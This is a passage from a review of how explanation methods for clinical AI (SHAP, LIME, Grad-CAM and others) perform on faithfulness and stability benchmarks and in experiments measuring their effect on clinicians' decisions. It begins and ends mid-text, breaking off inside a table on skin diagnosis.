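Here *n* is the number of features and *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. When the three-feature patient is compared with ordinary ward patients, the ranking is lactate, age, heart rate. When the comparison is with patients who have the same lactate, it is age, heart rate, lactate. The differences are 2 for lactate and 1 each for age and heart rate, so the squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Both explanations are correct, so the low correlation doesn't mean that one is wrong. SHAP and Occlusion-1 have a correlation of 1 for this patient even though their values differ widely.

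### Sixteen heat map methods on two MRI tasks

In 2022, Jin and colleagues tested 16 heat map methods against criteria of their own. The two tasks were grading brain tumours as lower-grade or high-grade from MRI scans and detecting a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. Only 12 of the methods ran on the knee scans. None of the 16 met the truthfulness criterion on both tasks, and none met the informative plausibility criterion on either.

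The researchers deleted parts of the scans in the order each method ranked them, then subtracted the result from that of a random order, so a score of zero means the method did no better than chance. On the brain scans, five methods scored about 0.5, including LIME, sampled Shapley values and guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals. On the knee scans, every method scored between −0.05 and 0.00. A method's rank on one task did not predict its rank on the other.

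The knee result may partly reflect the test, because deleting pixels reduced performance too little to clearly distinguish good pixel rankings from bad ones. For one knee model, the average AUROC during deletion was between 0.70 and 0.78 for the best method, the worst method and the random orders. The knee models averaged 0.79 on intact scans.

Jin and colleagues also created artificial brain scans in which one of the four MRI image types always revealed the tumour's grade, and they confirmed that the model relied on it. A faithful heat map should have highlighted the tumour in that image. The best method, guided backpropagation, put 49% of its highlighting there on average, and KernelSHAP put 8%. The ranking of methods in this test was unrelated to their ranking in the deletion test on real brain scans, although both are reasonable tests of truthfulness.

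To test informative plausibility, the researchers scored how well each heat map matched the medically relevant region, then compared the scores for correct and incorrect predictions. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in output, looked most promising. On the brain scans, its median plausibility was 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for incorrect ones. But the scores for the two groups overlapped too much for a doctor to use them to spot errors, and on the knee scans both medians were 0.20. Doctors might not do better by eye, since neurosurgeons who rated the brain heat maps agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.009).

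### The 2026 benchmark

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and on ten medical datasets, from CT scans to skin lesions. SHAP and LIME were not among the 11. The researchers used three networks: ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a transformer) and CLIP (a transformer trained to match images with captions). They ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks.

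No method was best overall. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's response over many noisy copies of the image, ranked first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base, second on CLIP and fourth on ResNet-50. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP. A hospital that replaces its image model may therefore also need to replace its explanation method.

All the methods also had similar infidelity, a measure of faithfulness, but their sensitivity, a measure of instability, varied by nearly a factor of ten. On photographs with ViT-Base, Grad-CAM tied for the best average rank with a combination of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but its sensitivity was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the combination. An explanation can be both faithful and unstable, because if the model itself reacts sharply to small changes in its input, an accurate explanation of it will also change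 sharply.

The benchmark is weaker evidence about particular methods than its rankings suggest. Two of its six measures are meant to track the model's confidence and its correctness separately, but their values are identical in the supplementary results tables of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, so the average counts one result twice. On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 put virtually every image in the same class, and both measures were exactly 0.500 for every method. On breast ultrasound images, the area under the deletion curve was above 0.9 for six methods, so the model's confidence stayed high while the test erased the evidence for its prediction. The margins are also small enough that some of the differences between winners may be noise. The two best methods for CT scans on ResNet-50 had an average rank of 4.83, compared with the 6 expected from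 random ranking.

Kowsar and colleagues tested only images that the model had classified correctly. This avoids explaining unreliable predictions, but it leaves out the cases in which a clinician most needs a warning.

### Noise, accidental and deliberate

Medical images pick up noise from scanners, lighting and file compression. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested ten explanation methods, eight for convolutional networks and two for transformers, on skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They lowered the contrast, compressed the images or added speckle. They also ran an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, searching for changes that made the most important pixels look unimportant while the predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

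The attack changed the explanations of every method, often drastically. SmoothGrad was the most robust method on convolutional networks. Under accidental noise, the most robust method depended on the measure used. The table compares explanations of the VGG16 network before and after the skin images lost contrast. The network's accuracy was 91% after the loss.

| Measure | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
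|---|---|---|
| Agreement between slightly blurred maps (1 = identical) | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Structural similarity (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Pixel-by-pixel distance (0 = identical) | 23.07 | 6.02 |

Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, is more stable on the first two measures and much less stable on the third. The first matters more to a doctor who wants to know where to look, because maps score higher on it when they highlight neighbouring pixels. The third depends partly on how much of the image a map highlights, and Grad-CAM++ tends to highlight broad areas.

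Stronger noise makes the results harder to interpret. JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin images from 91% to 77%, so its predictions changed for some patients. An explanation that stayed the same for those patients would have been wrong.

SmoothGrad's good result also conflicts with the other 2026 benchmark, where it had the worst (highest) sensitivity of all 11 methods on photographs with each of the three networks. On retinal scans with ResNet-50, however, its sensitivity was among the lowest. Stability depends on the explanation method, the model and the images together, so a hospital cannot infer it from a published ranking.

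### Disagreement on patient records

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, studied two models that use patient records from Australian hospitals. One predicts whether a ward patient will trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours, and the other whether a child will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The researchers built each as a gradient-boosted tree model and as a neural network, and trained each version five times. They explained both versions with SHAP, and the network also with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

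They then measured what researchers call the disagreement problem: different methods give different reasons for the same prediction.

| Agreement across all methods and runs | Ward deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Same leading factor | 84% | 55% |
| Same top two, in either order | 20% | under 1% |
| Same top three | under 3% | not reported |

These methods usually agree on the top factor for a ward patient, but a nurse who reads the first three bars of the chart as "the reasons" will almost always get a different list from another method or another training run. The direction of the effect was also more consistent near the top of the list. In the readmission task, SHAP's agreement on whether factors raised or lowered the risk was 97% for the leading factor, 75% for the top five and 41% for all factors.

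These figures combine two kinds of disagreement. The tree model and the neural network may use different factors, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. Vital signs are closely related, so methods can highlight different measurements of the same problem. For a hospital choosing a method for a single fixed model, the figures probably overstate how much the methods disagree.

Brankovic and colleagues also checked whether the leading factor matched the vital sign that later set off the alert. In 37% of the tree model's correct predictions, SHAP's leading factor was administrative, such as length of stay, so there was no vital sign to compare with the trigger. Such an explanation gives a doctor little to act on, but it may still be faithful to the model, which may have based its prediction on something other than the vital sign that set off the alert.

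### Lymph nodes under the microscope

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ directly. Three networks looked for breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue, and pathologists had outlined the tumour in 2,847 of the patches. Grad-CAM++ matched the outlines best, with an IoU of 0.52 against 0.46 for SHAP on the most accurate network, although this difference was not statistically significant. In the deletion test, SHAP came first with an AOPC of 0.61, and Grad-CAM++ followed with 0.57.

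The localisation result needs careful interpretation because of how the dataset defines its labels. A patch is labelled cancerous only if its central region, a ninth of its area, contains tumour. A network that had learned this rule perfectly would not need to use tumour near the edges, so a faithful map of the areas it used would score badly against an outline of all the tumour in the patch.

The methods differ more clearly in speed. Grad-CAM++ took 0.06 seconds per patch and SHAP took 14.2 seconds. A whole slide contains at least 10,000 patches, so explaining all of them would take about 10 minutes with Grad-CAM++ and 39 hours with SHAP on the same processor. da Silva suggests keeping SHAP for uncertain patches, but this plan still needs a trial with pathologists.

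The methods agreed fairly well. The Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, was 0.68 for SHAP and Grad-CAM++ and 0.71 for Grad-CAM++ and one version of LIME. da Silva proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods highlight, reasoning that such different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is reasonable but not safe, because methods that respond to the image rather than the model could agree closely without revealing anything about the model. Kowsar and colleagues cite earlier checks that found this behavior in several heat map methods, which drew similar maps before and after researchers scrambled the model's parameters. Guided backpropagation, the most truthful method in Jin and colleagues' tests on brain scans, can produce maps that don't reflect what the model has learned.

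### Testing the tests

Many measures of explanation quality conflict, so the measures themselves need testing. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tested seven, using eight attribution methods and two large collections of brain scans. The researchers compared each measure with known links between brain structure and the predicted outcome, and with radiologists' judgements. Many common measures had almost no correlation with this clinical evidence, and often reflected the type of network more than the quality of the explanation. Only stability across training runs did well throughout. This measure tests whether explanations stay the same when the same network is retrained from a different random start.

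Repeated training is therefore a sensible check, but it cannot replace tests of faithfulness, because the clinical evidence measures only plausibility. One training run might produce a model that relies on lactate, and the next a model that relies on creatinine. A method that gave the same explanation for both would get a better stability score than an accurate method, but it would be wrong about at least one model.

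### The 2025 meta-analysis

In *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 medical imaging studies and reported an average fidelity of 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP. They define fidelity as the correlation between the importance a method assigns to parts of an image and how much masking those parts changes the prediction.

The pooled studies almost certainly did not all measure fidelity, and Singh and colleagues list "limited standardization of fidelity measurement protocols" among their limitations. Heterogeneity (I²) was above 75%, so most of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The review's criteria allowed studies that tested only one explanation method, or that reported stability or accuracy but not fidelity. The results table gives the number of studies by medical specialty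 but not by method, so readers can't tell how many compared LIME with SHAP on the same model.

The term "SHAP" covers several procedures. In Jin and colleagues' deletion test on brain scans, three ways of estimating Shapley values scored 0.18, 0.31 and 0.51. An average over such variants therefore depends on which ones researchers used. The definition of fidelity may also favour LIME, because LIME itself works by masking parts of the image.

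The direct comparisons don't show this large advantage for LIME. LIME tied with sampled Shapley values on both of Jin and colleagues' tasks, and da Silva found SHAP more faithful than either version of LIME. The paper is also inconsistent. It later puts the fidelity of both LIME and SHAP at only 30–40%. It concludes that explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning in 55–68% of cases, but a correlation of 0.38 does not mean that 62% of explanations are wrong. The three averages are too unreliable for choosing a method.

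The review's stability results are easier to believe because they vary as the newer benchmarks would suggest. The rank correlation between SHAP explanations before and after adding 10% noise was 0.89 in radiology and 0.42 in ophthalmology.

### Methods against criteria

Each column in the table below covers one set of tests, so figures can be compared within a column but not between columns. The MRI columns come from Jin and colleagues, who measured faithfulness as the gain over random deletion, and the lymph node columns come from da Silva. The stability column gives the agreement that Repetto and colleagues found between blurred maps for ResNet-50 on skin images with reduced contrast. An empty cell means the test did not cover that method. The table omits free-text rationales because they provide no numbers to rank.

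| Method | Faithfulness, brain / knee MRI | Informative plausibility, MRI | Faithfulness, lymph nodes (AOPC) | Localisation, lymph nodes (IoU) | Seconds per patch, lymph nodes | Stability, skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.18 to 0.51 / −0.02 to 0.00 | Not met | 0.61 | 0.46 | 14.2 | |
| LIME | 0.51 / 0.00 | Not met | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.49 | 8.3 to 31.7 | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 / no test | Not met (brain only) | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
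| Grad-CAM++ | | | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 / −0.05 | Not met | | | | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 / −0.04 | Not met | | | | |
| Occlusion | 0.21 / −0.01 | Not met | | | | |

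## Experiments on whether an explanation improves clinicians' decisions

An explanation can pass every computational test and still leave a clinician's decision unchanged, or make it worse. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make when they see a prediction and its explanation with those they make when they see the prediction alone. The test of Prescience did not include that comparison.

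### Deciding twice

In a common design, the clinician judges a case unaided, sees the system's output and then judges the case again. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) used this design with 157 UK GPs, who read 20 descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and said how inclined they were to refer. They then saw a risk score from an unnamed algorithm and could revise their answers. They changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time but completely reversed their decision only 3% of the time, so counting only reversals would have missed most of the algorithm's influence.

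Researchers therefore often measure the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Weight of advice is 0 if the clinician ignores the system and 1 if the clinician adopts its estimate. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used this measure with 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant estimated the chance of a heart attack for two patients. They saw only the system's warning for one patient, but for the other they also saw which past diagnoses had led to the warning, which diagnoses, if present, would have changed it, and a short written summary. The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. The warning counted as an estimate of 100%, so a nurse who first put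 the risk at 40% would move to about 59% at a weight of 0.31.

Panigutti and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions. Other researchers add the explanation as a third step, after the unaided judgement and the bare prediction. This design is simpler to run, but by the third step the clinicians have also had more practice and may be tired.

### Why the advice must sometimes be wrong

The heart attack experiment included only patients for whom the warning was correct, so the apparent benefit of explanations could simply reflect greater trust in the advice. A participant who believed everything on the screen would have got a perfect score.

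To distinguish better judgement from simply following the system more often, a trial must include cases where the system is wrong. Suppose doctors disagree with a system on 100 cases, and one of them is right in each. An explanation makes the doctors switch to the system's answer in 80% of cases instead of 60%, whether or not the system is right. If the system is right in all 100, the doctors' correct answers rise from 60 to 80. If it is right in 50, they get 50 correct with or without the explanation, because with it they accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones.

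The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. For numerical estimates, somebody has to decide what "right" means. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, compare the model's error with the clinician's own first error:

| | Clinician moves towards the model | Clinician does not |
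|---|---|---|
| Model was closer to the truth | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model was no closer to the truth | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

This avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a correct estimate, but it classifies how clinicians respond to the model, regardless of how accurate their final estimate is. Suppose a pregnancy has lasted 200 days, a sonographer estimates 190 and the model estimates 215. If she changes her estimate to 200, she is exactly right, but the change counts as over-reliance in the table because the model's error was larger than her initial error.

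Decisions about drug doses are even harder to assess, because there may be no agreed correct dose. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) describes a simulation in which doctors examined a mannequin, prescribed for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and received recommendations designed to be safe or unsafe. In a pilot, doctors' judgements of whether the recommendations were safe matched the intended design 93% of the time. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), which also used six simulated patients, doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the recommendation. Doctors whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

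Researchers can also falsify the explanation while leaving the advice unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this for ten cases by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature, without telling the doctors. If doctors respond the same way to true and shuffled explanations, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

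### What the explanation adds to the prediction

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with 86 intensive care doctors. The AI Clinician, a system that learned from past intensive care records, recommended doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients. They had no help for some patients, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommendation, or that recommendation with a simple display of feature importance. The study compared doctors who had seen the same patient under different conditions.

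Fluid doses differed from those of unaided doctors by an average of 90 ml per hour when doctors saw only the recommendation, and by 85 ml per hour when they also saw the explanation. For vasopressors, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Seeing colleagues' doses had no significant effect. Adding the explanation did not measurably increase the time doctors took, but it did not make the recommendation more influential either.

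This seems to conflict with the heart attack experiment, where the explanation clearly influenced participants. One reason may be that the warning alone had no effect on most participants in that experiment, which left plenty of room for an explanation to persuade them. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that their recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion. They also mention that several doctors found the listed features physiologically implausible. Neither experiment shows whether the explanation improved care, since one used only correct advice and the other had no correct dose to compare with.

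When a case has a correct answer, most of the gain in clinicians' accuracy usually comes from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

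Nicolson and colleagues found the same pattern with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging age by eye was new to them. They judged 65 images three times, at least a day apart: alone, with the model's estimate, and with an explanation added. The explanation used a heat map to show which parts of the image resembled parts of training images of known age.

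The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and practice could also have produced it. Six participants improved when they saw the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect ran from a benefit of about 4.5 days to a harm of about 1.7, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit.

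The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better to copy it. Once they had the explanations, they relied on the model too little more often than too much. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024) also reports that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone. In such tasks, an explanation that makes clinicians more sceptical can lower their accuracy.

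More detailed explanations can also make clinicians less accurate. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked unaided, then used four versions of an AI system, with ten images for each. Their accuracy was about 74% when the system showed only its classification, and much the same when it also showed the probability of each class. Accuracy fell to about 66% when the system marked the tumour's location, and was about 67% when it marked the location at two levels of confidence. The most detailed version also took longer to use, and clinicians found it harder to understand.

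Participants did better with each of the four versions than alone, but they all saw the versions in the same order, so fatigue or harder images may explain part of the drop. The location marks are also a weak test of explanation, because they came from a network trained to outline tumours. They showed where a tumour might be rather than why the classifier had chosen its label.

### Heat maps that showed the fault

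Advocates of explanations hope above all that they will help clinicians catch errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see heat maps explaining the predictions.

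One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023). A doctor should have found this odd, since pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

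| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (interval for the difference, −2.7 to 7.2). The benefit could be worthwhile, but even the upper limit is smaller than the whole loss. If these estimates are right, showing the prediction alone does more harm than good once more than a fifth of cases are biased. With heat maps, the threshold is about a third. The difference between the two displays may be due to chance, so a hospital should not count on the higher threshold.

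These heat maps already showed the fault, so making them more faithful would not have solved the problem. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In an earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, explanations also failed to protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations, according to Nagendran and colleagues. Nicolson and colleagues add that explanations of incorrect predictions made treatment choices worse.

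### Usefulness ratings and measured influence

Many studies ask clinicians whether an explanation helped. The intensive care doctors rated the usefulness of the explanation they saw low, at an average of 2.22 out of 5 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. But the prescriptions of doctors who rated it useful were no closer to the explained recommendations than those of doctors who rated it useless. General enthusiasm for AI did not predict how closely doctors followed the recommendations either. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to assess explanations.

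In the heart attack experiment, the explanation influenced participants but left most of them unsatisfied, and it did not raise their stated trust in the system. Breast clinicians' trust also stayed about the same across the four versions, but their accuracy fell with the two that marked the tumour's location.

In the fetal age experiment, by contrast, participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their errors more (a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). This does not necessarily contradict the intensive care result, because Nicolson and colleagues compared ratings with accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues compared them with how closely clinicians followed the advice. The correlation also rests on only ten people. Even if it holds up, a hospital could not use such ratings to choose in advance who should see explanations, because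 clinicians gave them after using the explanations. Confidence was a poorer guide to improvement, since it rose slightly on average with explanations although the average error did not fall significantly.

### Telling clinicians when the system tends to be wrong

A system can also report how reliable its prediction is without explaining the prediction. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this to designers of clinical systems, based on an experiment with 272 participants. According to their summary, stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did.

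Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited ordinary US adults online, not clinicians, for the experiment first reported in *Beyond Predictions*. Participants guessed whether people in a Californian survey earned more than $80,000 a year, with advice from a model that was right in 80% of cases. They made 40 guesses and learned after each one whether they had been correct. To group similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to separate the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. Each end point of the tree is one group, and the screen showed how often the model had been right for that group.

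The researchers chose eight cases that the model got wrong. In four of them, the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both below 80%, which was a fair warning that the prediction might be wrong. In the other four, both figures were above 80%, which was misleading. The last two columns compare the odds that participants followed wrong advice with the odds when they saw the prediction alone.

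| Participants saw | Correct answers | Odds of following wrong advice, fair warning | Odds of following wrong advice, misleading signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and model's confidence | 82.5% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Showing the model's accuracy on similar cases helped, but showing its confidence score helped at least as much. Both gains were significant only in comparison with having no AI. Similar-case accuracy added 2.5 points over the prediction alone, and Behzad and colleagues do not report a test of that difference. In the original data, people who saw the similar-case figure were more likely to follow wrong but confident advice than people who saw only the prediction, although Gurney and colleagues call the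 figure especially valuable in such cases. They were somewhat less likely to follow it than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not significant.

Still, the two groups who saw case-specific reliability did slightly better than the model's 80%, whereas the sonographers never outperformed the model. Showing case-specific reliability deserves a trial with clinicians. On a ward, the screen might show how many earlier alarms for patients recovering from bowel surgery were followed by a real deterioration. A nurse would probably not get the immediate feedback these participants had, and so would have more trouble learning when to believe the figure.

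### Validation or explanation

Figures of this kind come from validation, which measures how often a model is right on patients it has not seen. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued for relying on validation rather than on current explanations of single predictions. As Nicolson and colleagues quote them, testing a model thoroughly at its own hospital and elsewhere is "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". A heat map may highlight a kidney, for example, but the doctor has to guess by intuition whether the model recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. They accepted that explanations can be useful for studying a model's behaviour as a whole.

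The results with the biased X-ray models support this view, since clinicians still followed the prediction when they could see the wrong region highlighted. A participant in Nicolson and colleagues' study reached the same view from practice, writing that if the algorithm had been proven accurate, "this is as much explanation as I need".

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a hospital can both validate a model thoroughly and explain it. They also think the gap mostly affects images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. Doctors can interpret a glucose result, so if they see that it drove a prediction, they can judge whether that makes sense. This is plausible, but the intensive care experiment used such features and found no added influence from the explanations. It had no correct dose to compare with, so it is still unknown whether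 explanations of patient records help doctors catch errors.

Their argument about the limits of trials is stronger. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can be out of date by the time they finish. An explanation can expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. It could score well on past records and fail when the pattern of visits changed. But a developer can find such a fault by studying the whole model, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues allow, so the example does not show that a nurse needs an explanation with every alert.

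Cinà and colleagues also reject the ethicist Alex John London's comparison of opaque models with drugs. They prefer the comparison with an X-ray machine. Only people who understand something of how the machine works may operate it, because it can fail in ways that they need to control. Cinà and colleagues expect training to reduce the misreading of explanations, and point out that nobody abandoned p-values because researchers misuse them. The experiments so far hardly test whether training has this effect. Nicolson and colleagues gave participants written instructions and demonstration videos, but none of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before, and they saw the explanations in only one round of the study. Clinicians who worked with the same display for months might learn when to distrust it, or might stop looking at it.

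## Experiments that compare text, charts and heat maps

Experiments that compare charts, heat maps and text are hard to interpret because the information usually changes along with the format. For example, a sentence about lactate and a bar for lactate in a chart may come from different calculations, or the sentence may add medical knowledge that the bar lacks.

### SHAP charts and simpler text

In a follow-up to the experiment in which GPs saw a cancer risk score, Pálfi and colleagues added a bar chart showing how much each feature contributed to the score. The chart did not increase the GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of it, possibly because they found the chart hard to understand. Rago and colleagues, who describe this result, therefore tested whether a simpler calculation or plain text would be easier to follow.

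The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students at UK universities. They read about four fictitious patients and, for each one, saw QCancer's risk estimate and an explanation of it. For two of the patients, everyone saw a chart of SHAP values. For the other two, half the participants saw a chart of Occlusion-1 values and the other half saw those values as text. An Occlusion-1 value shows how the predicted risk would change if one input returned to its reference value. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table shows how many points higher the Occlusion-1 explanations scored than the SHAP chart, with 95% confidence intervals.

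| Compared with the SHAP chart | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 text | 0.80 (0.42 to 1.19) | 0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) | 0.46 (0.12 to 0.81) | 0.23 (−0.25 to 0.71) |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 0.04 (−0.37 to 0.45) | 0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) | 0.39 (−0.03 to 0.80) | 0.57 (0.04 to 1.10) |

Both groups felt that they understood the text better than the SHAP chart. The trust results are mixed, since the public trusted the text significantly more than the SHAP chart, while the students did so only for the Occlusion-1 chart. (The paper also prints a mean trust rating for SHAP among students that contradicts its own text, so the regression estimates in the table are safer to use.)

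Rago and colleagues suggest that a preference for text may explain the whole advantage in understanding. This fits the public's ratings, which were 1.06 points higher for Occlusion-1 text than for the Occlusion-1 chart and almost the same for the two charts. It does not fit the students' ratings, which were about equal for Occlusion-1 text and charts (a difference of −0.09). The students rated the Occlusion-1 chart above SHAP by nearly as much as they rated the text above SHAP. Only one of these two differences is statistically significant, but that is a poor reason to treat them differently.

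Nobody in the experiment saw SHAP values as text, so the SHAP chart and the Occlusion-1 text differ in both calculation and format. A hospital therefore cannot conclude that its SHAP charts would be clearer as sentences.

People can also feel they understand an explanation when they don't. After each explanation, participants had to pick the correct meaning of its percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For SHAP, the estimated success rate was about 32% among the public and 24% among students, neither clearly different from guessing. For Occlusion-1 it was 24% and 39%, and only the students did better than chance. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature, which had the longest bar, for at least three of the four patients.

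The test may be a little unfair to SHAP. One of the options counted as wrong described the percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature. SHAP values divide up the difference between the patient's risk and the reference risk, so that answer is nearly right when the reference risk is close to zero.

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, come closer to testing SHAP in words. Their model reads transcripts of psychiatric interviews and predicts whether a person is at high risk of psychosis. SHAP gives each word a value, and 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants rated several ways of presenting these values on a five-point scale of interpretability:

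| Presentation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Heat map over the transcript | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Sentence with the highest average SHAP value | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with a written summary | 4.32 |

The largest improvement, about 1.5 points, came from replacing one bar chart with another that grouped the words by symptom. Moving from the symptom chart to a sentence added only about half a point. Much of the sentences' advantage over an ordinary SHAP chart therefore came from using units that clinicians think in. The software uses SHAP only to choose which sentence to show, so it doesn't have to put a SHAP value into words, but the reader doesn't learn how much that sentence contributed. Fong and colleagues collected ratings and did not test whether any version improved decisions.

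*ContextualSHAP* (2025) kept the SHAP chart and added text from a language model. Average clarity ratings from lay participants rose from 1.55 to 3.28, while readers with medical expertise could interpret the chart without the extra text. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that text helps readers with the least expertise most.

### Four formats in skin diagnosis

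*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that help leads to better decisions among 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied decorative reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

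Each participant diagnosed 12 photographs of skin, with and without help from an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four displays:

- the predicted diagnosis and the model's confidence
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- three similar images that had the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a short text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images

Another model made the diagnosis. GPT-4V received the photograph and that diagnosis, with instructions to give the reasons for it, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V therefore gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

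The lay participants had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, but this average combines large gains and large losses. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
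| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
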